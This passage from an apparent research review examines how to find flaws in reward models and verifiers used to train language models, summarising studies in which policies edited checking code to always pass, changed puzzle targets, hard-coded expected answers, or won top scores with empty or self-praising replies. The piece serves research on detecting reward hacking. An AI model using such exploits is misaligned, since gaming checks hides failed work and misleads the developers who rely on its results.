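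Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to score text from the model they were built on higher than other reward models do. This preference is a flaw if the familiar style scores higher without being better. But a policy from the same family may already use the style in nearly every response, which leaves little variation for training to act on. A policy from another family could drift towards the style during training, and a tester would be more likely to notice that change. The same-family policy that is best for training may therefore be a poor choice for finding this flaw.

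Choosing how strong a policy to use involves a compromise. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak policy for their best-of-16 comparison because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the 16 responses differed too little to distinguish the reward models.

### Adding an exploit to the starting policy

The most direct experiment is to make an exploit more likely in the starting policy and then train against an unchanged reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the problem in one file and the code that checks its answer in another, and it can edit both. The training reward is 1 if the check passes. A hidden check against the original puzzle gives the true reward, and a response counts as a hack if it passes the editable check but fails the hidden one.

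Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight off-the-shelf models on this reward with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack it. The other six got better at solving the puzzle. A tester who had used only those six would have reported no flaw in the reward, even though it could be defeated by editing a file.

They then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. That model sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and Khalifa and colleagues kept every solution that passed the visible check, so about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) were hacks. The fine-tuned models still hacked at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, but by the end Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96% of its responses. The few hacking examples made the difference, rather than fine-tuning itself. When Khalifa and colleagues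 removed them and repeated the training, the model's hacking rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles.

The same examples affected other models much less. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, while Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether a higher share of hacks would change this, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama3.2-3B then reached about 80% with all three sets, even the one with only 100 hacks, so the share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at around 50% with the other two. Its instruction-tuned version had reached about 60% without this fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on mostly honest examples may also make an exploit less likely to emerge.

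The two models also exploited the reward in different ways. Almost every hack by the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B replaced the checking code with something that always passed. Every hack by Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned by reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues think the examples taught a specific method, and o4-mini did sometimes alter the checking code. But the two models also differ in size, so the comparison cannot show whether the examples caused the difference. Both loopholes were present in the reward throughout, and a tester who trained only one of these models would have found only one of them. If the tester had locked the checking code in response to the 7B model's outputs, a model could still have changed the target.

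*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on data in which 10% of examples were hacks. When trained with reinforcement learning on the visible reward, the fine-tuned model quickly learned the exploit. When trained with a different method, VARL, the same model hacked very little. A test can therefore miss an exploit even when the starting policy has already seen it.

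Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B not to modify the tests, hacking fell below 20% during training, even though the loophole was still there. The stricter wording also reduced the rate of correct solutions to zero, so it would hardly work as a fix. In general, if a policy doesn't try an exploit, its outputs won't reveal the flaw.

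Training on one reward can also change what a policy does under another. Khalifa and colleagues took models trained on the puzzle and gave them programming problems from HumanEval, with some of the tests visible. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, an LLM monitor flagged 41% of those by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as hacks, up from 4% for the original model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% to 38%. The hacks hard-coded expected answers, which the models had not learned from the puzzle. A developer who reuses a trained policy to test a new reward may therefore start with a much higher rate of exploits than one who starts with the original model.

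All of these rewards are programs that return pass or fail, and Khalifa and colleagues do not claim that their results cover learned reward models. They note that researchers have found the same kind of tampering in production training, including MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The percentages are unlikely to carry over to graded scores, but results should still depend on what the policy already does, because both kinds of training rely on sampled responses.

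### Do more capable policies find more flaws?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this question before reinforcement learning on language models became common. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and trained a range of neural networks on each, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly past a certain size.

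In one task, the network controlled a few cars among many simulated human drivers on a motorway with a slip road. The true aim was short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the motorway traffic flowed faster and the average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars never arrived. A tester who tried only the smaller networks would have had no reason to suspect a flaw in the reward.

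Greater capability did not always bring out a flaw. In a version of the Atari game Riverraid that rewarded survival without shooting, larger networks mostly flew better and also scored more points in the real game. These networks were trained for a single task, and the larger ones could learn strategies that the smaller ones could not. A larger language model also differs from a smaller one in the tendencies it starts with from pretraining.

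Later results for language models are less consistent. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack without examples, but the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not. After fine-tuning on the 1.2% mixture, several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters hacked more than the smaller ones, but Llama3.1-8B did not hack at all. With more hacking examples, the smaller models hacked much more. Size evidently matters less here than what the model has already learned to do. It is still risky to test a reward with a weak policy and then use it to train a strong one, but even if the strongest available policy doesn't hack the reward, a weaker one might.

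### New behaviour or old behaviour made common?

How much a clean result shows also depends on whether reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that the starting policy would practically never show. Wu and colleagues' comparisons suggested that this is uncommon for correct answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that current training only increases the likelihood of solutions the starting policy can already produce.

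In one study, base models and their trained versions made up to 1,024 attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with many. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the success rate of a single attempt from 26% to 43%, but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

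Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were among the responses the base model was most likely to write. They checked this on only two competition problems, with 16 responses to each, so it adds little to the much broader counts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites further evidence that training mainly activates latent abilities.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. The late breakthroughs in the *RL Grokking Recipe* and the questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved but its base model did not are also evidence against a strict limit. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result, and they suggest better exploration as one way past the limit. Overall, the evidence fits a strong tendency better than a strict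 limit. It also concerns correct answers, and the hacking experiments do not settle whether the same tendency holds for exploits. The starting rates in Countdown-Code, for example, were near zero, but that could mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion.

If Yue and colleagues' conclusion also holds for exploits, finding none in a large sample of the starting policy's responses rules out most of the exploits that training would reveal. If training can go well beyond the starting policy, sampling can't replace the training run, and finding no exploits after 500 steps is weak evidence about what 5,000 steps would produce.

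Even on the first view, a clean result applies only to the policy the tester started from. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, does extend the range of problems it can solve. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on o4-mini's solutions was also distillation, and the model went from not using the loophole to using it almost every time. A developer who fine-tunes the policy on another model's outputs should therefore test the reward again, even if the reward has not changed.

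## Do different search methods find different flaws?

Different search methods can find different flaws in the same reward model, even from the same starting policy, because each method can produce only some outputs. In the most direct comparison, Tiwari and colleagues tested process reward models, which score solutions step by step, using edits, gradient-based token search and reinforcement learning.

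### Three tests of process reward models

Scoring a whole solution requires combining the step scores. The Skywork models estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so Tiwari and colleagues used the estimate after the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

In the mildest test, which involves no search, GPT-4o edited existing solutions in eight ways. Four kinds of edit kept the reasoning intact, for example by rephrasing it. The other four introduced errors or separated the solution from its question. Skywork-7B and Qwen both passed on the harmless edits, none of which changed the average score by more than 0.04. Among the harmful edits, inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's average score by 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15, while deleting the question lowered Qwen's by 0.07 and Skywork's by 0.20.

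The results for solutions paired with the wrong question are unclear. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch and Qwen mostly does not, but their averages show a larger drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). With edits, the tester knows what changed but finds only the flaws that someone thought to test for.

Token search doesn't need a list of suspected flaws. Tiwari and colleagues optimized a block of tokens on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, then tested it on eight flawed solutions to 2025 problems. The 100 tokens that raised Skywork-1.5B's average score to 0.954 on the first set also raised it from 0.305 to 0.924 on the second, so the exploit also worked on new problems. On the first set, Skywork-7B's score rose only slightly and Qwen's fell. The samples are small, and the paper lists a single random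 seed.

In a separate run, the optimized input did not have to consist of real tokens. A single vector then raised Skywork-1.5B's score substantially. No policy can output such a vector, so this weakness matters for training only if real text can also exploit it.

For the third test, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mathematical error, so a model that detects errors has nothing to penalize.

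| Reward model | Score change: false assumption / question deleted | Token search, 100 tokens | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | not tested | 0.237 → 0.954 | reward above 0.8, accuracy at most 3–4% |
| Skywork-7B | −0.15 / −0.20 | 0.287 → 0.346 | not tested |
| Qwen-7B | −0.78 / −0.07 | 0.658 → 0.437 | reward 1.0, accuracy 0% |

The edits hinted at Qwen's problem. Its score barely changed when the question was missing, which suggests that the score depends little on whether a response answers the question. But all the edits started from full solutions, so none of them tested an empty reply.

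The paper's abstract combines results from the two training runs when it reports rewards above 0.9, accuracy below 4%, and 43% of the reward gain from style. The rewards above 0.9 come from the Qwen run, where accuracy was zero. The peak accuracy of 3–4% comes from the Skywork run, where the paper reports rewards above 0.8.

The 43% also applies only to Skywork, and Tiwari and colleagues measured it on the 2025 problems. The original policy scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy scored 0.641. When they rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. They attribute this drop to style, which gives

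$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%.$$

The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so much of this remainder may come from exploits that don't depend on wording rather than from better reasoning. Rephrasing also changes many features at once, so it is an imprecise test of which features produced the gain.

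### Does token search find the worst case?

Tiwari and colleagues state that their token search "establishes worst-case bounds". A worst-case bound would be a score that no flawed response can exceed. For Qwen, the search ended at a score of 0.437, but the same flawed solutions had scored 0.658 before any tokens were added, and reinforcement learning found a worthless reply that scored 1.0.

The best score a search finds is only a lower bound on the highest possible score. This bound is informative for Skywork-1.5B, where a flawed solution can evidently score 0.954. For Qwen, a tester learns less from the search than from the original solutions.

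Part of the difference between 0.437 and 1.0 comes from what each method could change. The token search could only insert text between the question and the flawed solution. If a step contains the error 7 × 8 = 54, the inserted text has to make the reward model give the solution a high score despite the error, whereas a trained policy can leave the step out. Qwen may therefore be easy to fool with an empty reply even if it is hard to fool with inserted tokens.

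It is also possible that the search missed effective tokens. On Skywork-1.5B, the 100-token run began at a score of 0.11, less than half the solutions' score with nothing added. The unoptimized tokens apparently lowered the score, so the search first had to recover that loss. If the same happened with Qwen, the search may have recovered only part of the loss. A simple check would be to insert 100 tokens of filler, such as line breaks. If the score stayed near 0.658, the filler would be better than the block the search found.

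### When gradients are uninformative

Researchers working on image classifiers had already run into this problem. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers usually find such changes by following the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that appeared to withstand these attacks, and found that seven relied on gradients that gave the attacker no useful direction.

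The gradients failed for different reasons. Some defences included operations without a usable derivative. Others added randomness, so a gradient computed from one random draw was misleading. A few passed the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues designed an attack for each case. When an operation had no usable derivative, they ran the classifier unchanged but computed the gradient as if a similar smooth function had replaced it. The new attacks partly defeated one defence and completely defeated six, whose accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9%.

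The adversarial images had existed all along, and better searches found them. By contrast, a classifier trained on adversarial examples kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues believe its gradients were informative.

Gradients can become less useful for search even when no one adds a special operation. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers with the same architecture after supervised training and after reinforcement learning. Under a standard gradient attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, accuracy was about 5% after supervised training and 56% after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this gap to the difficulty of finding effective directions with gradient-based search in classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. If so, the gap reflects the difficulty of the search at least as much as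 the number of images that would fool each classifier.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of uninformative gradients, and Qwen's results resemble two of them. One is that an attack without gradients does better than an attack with them. Reinforcement learning, which used only the reward model's scores, reached 1.0, while the gradient search reached 0.437. Another is that a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. The gradient search reached 0.355 with one token and 0.354 with 50.

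The comparison with reinforcement learning is imperfect because the warning sign assumes that both attacks can choose from the same inputs. The absence of warning signs wouldn't be conclusive either, because the five signs do not cover every case, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

### Could taking the minimum mislead the search?

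Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Qwen resists token search because its score is the minimum over steps, so raising one step's score lowers another's. If they are right, the minimum could make gradients uninformative, much as the image defences did. Their experiments do not test this hypothesis.

If step $w$ has the lowest score, then

$$R=\min_i r_i,\qquad \nabla R=\nabla r_w,$$

so the gradient contains no information about the other steps. Suppose two steps score 0.1 and 0.3. A change of tokens that raises the lower score to 0.2 looks like progress, but if it also reduces the other score to 0.05, the minimum falls. The search then works on the other step and may undo what it has just done. Very small changes would reduce this problem, but a search that must end with real tokens cannot always make small changes.

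A smoother version of the minimum would allow a test. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace each step score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

and add up the results. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, this sum approaches the minimum. At a higher temperature, every step contributes to the gradient. A tester could keep the true minimum as the score but follow the gradient of the smoothed version, as Athalye and colleagues did with image defences. If Qwen's score then rose well above 0.658, uninformative gradients would be the likely explanation for the original failure.

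However, the minimum can't explain all the resistance that Tiwari and colleagues found, because the token search also barely raised Skywork-7B's score, which depends only on the last step. They think the model's larger size helped it resist.

Cheng and colleagues introduced the smoothed minimum of step scores to prevent reward hacking during training. When training adds up the step scores, a policy can compensate for wrong steps with enough high-scoring ones. Their policy learned to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. With the minimum, one bad step lowers the value of the whole response, and training matched the performance of training with verifiable rewards in about 30% of the training steps. Pan and colleagues, in their survey of reward modelling, also describe the minimum as a protection against reward hacking.

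Scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step blocks exploits that add high-scoring steps, but a policy can still exploit it by omitting difficult steps. The policy trained against Qwen did this with replies that had no content, and so no bad step. Cheng and colleagues also observed hacking with responses of one step or none.

### How hard did each method search?

If one method finds a flaw and another misses it, the first may simply have searched harder. KL divergence from the starting policy seems a natural measure of effort, but Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that it is unsuitable for comparing methods. They ran PPO as well as best-of-n against the same proxy reward models. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve given earlier, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, but for reinforcement learning it followed

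$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $d$ is again the square root of the divergence and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and they note that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

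Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Divergence is a poor measure of optimization effort partly because some changes to a policy don't affect the reward. Suppose training makes a policy begin every response with a greeting that it originally used once in 1,000 responses, and the greeting doesn't affect the score. The divergence is then at least 6.9 nats, about the same as for best-of-n with 2,700 samples, but the greeting brings the policy no closer to exploiting a flaw in the reward model. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

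When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores but later reached a higher peak gold score.

Even within reinforcement learning, policies at the same divergence could exploit the proxy to different degrees. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without improving the gold score. In the comments on Gao's online summary of the paper, the researchers said they had found this result sensitive to training settings and were less confident in it than in their other results.

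Aouad and colleagues found that best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning scale almost identically with the amount of preference data. But the idealized form only reweights 8,192 responses sampled from the starting policy, so it cannot produce a response outside that sample. They leave actual policy training to future work.

The proxy score has its own drawback as a measure of effort, because a method that searches for a long time and finds nothing will score as low as one that hardly searched. To compare how many flaws methods find, it makes more sense to give each the same number of calls to the reward model or the same computing time, and then measure recall on known flaws.

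### Searches designed to find failures

Some searches look specifically for responses whose score and quality disagree.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, present REFORM, which uses the reward model to guide a policy token by token. To find bad responses with high scores, they start from a policy trained on preference data with the labels flipped, so that it learns to write what people rejected. At each position, the search considers this policy's $k$ most likely next tokens and picks the token $v$ that maximizes

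$$r(x,y_{<i}v)+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $\pi^-$ is the policy trained on flipped preferences, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favours likely text. The flipped policy is supposed to keep the response bad while the reward model steers it towards a high score. To find good responses with low scores, the search starts from a policy trained on the original preferences and steers towards low scores.

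This method can write text that sampling would almost never produce. It could write the twelve-token string from the earlier example, which has a probability of $10^{-12}$, in a single pass if the reward model scored each token above the alternatives. But it cannot choose a token outside the top $k$, so it may never produce triple spaces. The reward model was also trained on complete responses, and Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that its score for a partial response is an imperfect guide. If an exploit raises the score only once it is complete, the scores for partial responses will not guide the search towards it.

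Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models built from Mistral 7B and trained on two safety datasets. They compared it with random changes to the text and with a language model that varied named attributes of the responses. REFORM was better at finding good responses with low scores. It did about as well as the alternatives at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the only exploits of the two, but its coverage was lower. Unfairly low scores can still harm training by steering a policy away from good answers, but they don't produce high-scoring outputs for a tester to read. Pathmanathan and Huang note that their method finds examples of failures without explaining them, and may not generate every kind of failure.

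Adv-RM, from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* by Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, uses a second reward model to judge quality. It trains a policy with reinforcement learning on the reward

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>t(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The target reward model gives the score $r_1$ and the second model gives $r_2$, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $t(x)$ is the starting policy's average score on the prompt, and $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. At $\lambda=10$, lowering the second model's score by one point increases the reward as much as raising the target's score by ten. Training therefore mainly rewards text that the second model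 scores very low and the target still scores above average.

"Adversarial Training of Reward Models" compared Adv-RM with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and with ordinary training against the target reward model, run for three times as long as it took to produce the best policy. Human judges rated 50 samples from each method. An attack counted as successful if the target gave the higher score to the response that the judges thought was worse.

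| Target reward model | TextFooler | Prolonged ordinary training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on which model judges it. Adv-RM's attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B had a success rate of 71% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and 24% with Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the exploits may fool LLM judges too.

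The methods also produced different kinds of output. In a separate test with a simulated gold reward, prolonged ordinary training often gave good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. In tests on the three public reward models, Adv-RM found that Skywork-Gemma gives high scores to responses that only repeat the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation.

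These are real flaws, but their discovery doesn't show that ordinary training would exploit them. An Adv-RM response only has to score above the starting policy's average, while a policy trained on the target's score alone keeps moving towards the highest scores it can find. Text without punctuation might score above that average but below a well-formatted answer.

Adv-RM can also miss flaws that ordinary training finds easily. If self-praise raises both reward models' scores by one point, it changes the adversarial reward by $1-10=-9$ points, so training steers the policy away from it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a bad response if all the reward models overrate it. Shared errors seem especially likely in their simulated test, where both reward models learned from the same preference data and differed only in the order they saw it.

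The details of the objective matter as much as the choice of method. In the simulated test, Adv-RM's success rate under a strict criterion was 93%. It fell to 16% when Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two reward models equally, and to zero when they removed the score threshold.

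## How many flaws does a search miss when the flaws are known?

Running several searches on one reward model can show that each finds flaws the others miss, but not how many flaws they all miss. To measure recall, which is the share of existing flaws that a search finds, a tester needs a list of the flaws that exist. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary reward model, so testers plant flaws of their own. The simplest way is to choose a feature and add a bonus $b$ to the score of every response that has it:

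$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,y\text{ has the feature}\,].$$

The tester then searches $r'$ as if the bonus were unknown and counts how many planted flaws turn up.

### Error seeding

Software testers used this method decades earlier. As *Software Quality*, a 1998 magazine article, explains, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in 1972 that one member of a test team should insert a known number of faults into a program and the others should then look for faults. Suppose they find $s$ of $S$ planted faults, along with $n$ natural ones. If they find the same share of both kinds, the total number of natural faults is about

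$$N\approx n\cdot\frac{S}{s}.$$

Suppose a search finds 6 of 10 planted flaws, a recall of 60%, along with 9 natural flaws. If its recall is the same for natural flaws, there are about $9/0.6=15$ of them, and the search missed about 6.

With so few planted flaws, the estimate is rough. When a search finds 6 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 26% to 88%, which puts the number of natural flaws between about 10 and 34. False alarms can also inflate the estimate. The tester knows that the planted flaws are real, but someone has to judge whether each natural one is. If 3 of the 9 natural flaws found turn out to be harmless, the estimate falls from 15 to 10.

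The condition that planted and natural faults are equally easy to find is harder to satisfy. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a Simon Fraser University course page, states the assumption that planted faults are representative of actual ones. In a 2005 conference paper, Andrews tested this on programs with known faults. Faults generated by small automatic changes to the code resembled real ones, but faults that people had planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Using hand-planted faults would then lead testers to overestimate the number of natural faults. If they find 60% of planted faults but 80% of natural ones, finding 9 natural faults would lead them to estimate that 15 exist, when the actual number is about 11.

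With reward models, the error could easily go the other way. A tester has to think of a flaw before planting it and usually needs an automatic way to recognise it, so planted flaws tend to involve familiar features such as lists or stock phrases. A language model that proposes flaws was probably trained on text about these features, whereas flaws nobody has thought of may be much harder to find.

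Natural flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. A reward model might have nine flaws as easy to find as the bold headings in the toy example and a hundred as hard to find as the triple spaces. A search that found the nine easy ones and 6 of 10 planted flaws would still lead to an estimate of 15 natural flaws, when there are 109.

### Eight planted flaws

Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL, an environment for planting flaws in an LLM judge (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One judge uses a rubric, a written list of criteria, to give each response a clean score between 0 and 1. A second judge looks for a single feature and adds 0.5 points if it is present. The clean score stands in for the true reward. When two of the researchers graded a sample of responses, their scores differed from the clean scores by 0.095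 on average.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. For each dataset, they planted four reward flaws, one per run. The lexical flaw rewarded particular wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone flaw rewarded blessing phrases, the self-praise flaw rewarded responses that praised themselves, and the format flaw rewarded a rigid three-part structure.

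To date the start of hacking, they tracked the gap between the average biased and clean scores, and the share of top-scoring responses that had the feature. They defined the onset as the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds, tried 12 pairs of thresholds, and used the most frequent result. Each flagged response gains 0.5 points, so a gap of 0.1 means the second judge flags 20% of responses. The onset therefore marks when an exploit has become fairly common, which may be long after the policy first produced it.

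| Dataset | Planted flaw | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
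| VerInstruct | tone | none | – | – |
| HealthBench | format | none | – | – |

Training exploited six of the eight flaws, a recall of 75% (95% confidence interval: 35% to 97%). A tester who stopped at step 100 would have seen only two of the flaws, and one who stopped at step 400 would have seen four.

Self-praise was the slowest flaw to appear and lowered test scores the most. After training on VerInstruct without a planted flaw, the policy scored 33.3 on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following. It scored 27.3 with either the lexical or the format flaw, and 23.7 with the self-praise flaw. On HealthBench, the score was 47.4 without a planted flaw, 44.4 with the lexical flaw, 43.2 with the tone flaw and 36.1 with the self-praise flaw. A tester who stopped at step 400 would have missed self-praise on both datasets.

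The policy never exploited the tone flaw on VerInstruct or the format flaw on HealthBench, although it exploited each on the other dataset. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the policy would need much longer to discover the bonus in these cases, because blessing phrases are rare in instruction following and rigid structures are rare in medical answers. Their explanation fits the earlier argument that training cannot reinforce what the policy doesn't write, but they did not extend the runs to test it.

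The conditions also favoured the search in some ways. Half a point is a large bonus on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy had no other planted flaw to exploit. On HealthBench, the lexical flaw's onset came later when the bonus was smaller, at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. Many natural flaws may carry smaller bonuses than any of these.

### Why some planted flaws took longer

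Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the onsets by how often each feature occurred in good responses early in training. They counted a response as successful if its clean score exceeded 0.5. If a share $p_1$ of successful responses and a share $p_0$ of unsuccessful ones have the feature, the odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{p_1\,(1-p_0)}{p_0\,(1-p_1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the feature is equally common in successful and unsuccessful responses. The value for self-praise on VerInstruct was 0.53, so if 5% of unsuccessful responses contained self-praise, about 2.7% of successful ones would.

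Training on the clean score should also make features that tend to accompany good answers more common, and those that tend to accompany bad answers less common. For example, if responses with self-praise average 0.3 points lower on the clean score, a 0.5-point bonus for self-praise gives them a net advantage of only 0.2 points.

Within each dataset, the three onsets come in the predicted order. But there are only six runs, and self-praise has the lowest odds ratio and the latest onset on both datasets, so the two results may have the same cause. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. Random orderings would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

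The experiments with other bonuses weaken the case that flaws with higher odds ratios appear earlier. They compare the format flaw on VerInstruct with the lexical flaw on HealthBench. With a bonus of 0.3, format had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). The same happened with a bonus of 1.0. With a bonus of 0.5, the odds ratios fit the prediction over the first 60 steps but not over the first 30. The paper nevertheless says that the relationship holds for all three bonuses. It may still hold within a single dataset, since these comparisons mix two.

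Pooling the first 60 steps can also create an association between the feature and successful responses. If both become more common during those steps, the pooled odds ratio rises above 1 even if the two are unrelated at every step, because the later steps contain more of both. Flaws with early onsets are the most likely to be affected. The tone flaw on HealthBench reached its onset at step 68, so its feature was probably already becoming more common during the first 60 steps.

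The odds ratio also leaves out the prior rate. A feature that occurs in one response in a million can have an odds ratio of 1 but would hardly ever appear during training. So the paper explains the six successes by association with good answers and the two failures by rarity. Measuring the odds ratio and prior rate of all eight flaws before training would show how much each contributes.

Flaws also differed in how fast they spread after onset. In five of the six runs, the exploit rate rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was format on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the bonus. To find out why, Wang, Hao and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to write each pattern 300 times. It succeeded every time for the lexical pattern, 98.7% of the time for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. They conclude that patterns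 that are hard to generate spread slowly.

This is plausible, but the only evidence is one slow run and one low success rate. The policy also didn't always discover the reward for a pattern it could produce on request. It wrote blessing phrases almost every time it was asked, but never learned to exploit them when trained on VerInstruct.

### When nobody notices the exploit

A tester can miss a flaw even when training exploits it. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested several automatic detectors on the six runs with hacking. They gave the detectors the prompts and responses, but not how much of the score came from the planted bonus. One detector was a language model that examined three responses from each of 16 training steps, without comparing the steps. It missed the exploits in all three HealthBench runs, and giving it the scores did not help. A tester who relied on it would have found only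 three of the eight planted flaws.

Detectors that could compare early and late steps and run their own counts raised an alarm in all six runs. The most accurate one placed five of the onsets within 16 steps of the reference but was 82 steps late on format, which had spread gradually. Some detectors misdescribed what they had found. One attributed the self-praise exploit on HealthBench to longer responses and dated it to step 158 instead of 460. Because all six runs contained hacking, a detector that always raised an alarm would also have been right about all six. Testing the detectors on the two runs without hacking could have shown whether they raised false alarms.

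### A search for natural flaws

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy combined a search for natural flaws with a small test on planted ones. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, a public reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests for a political opinion, generated prompts for each, and collected responses from six open language models. A language model then proposed and varied features as described earlier. In the final check, three models each added every feature to fresh responses, in case one of them tended to change something else too.

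The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They included ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" and adding an uncited quotation from a named official. On a separate test set, 10 of the 17 passed a strict significance test for both the reward model's preference and the LLM judge's dislike.

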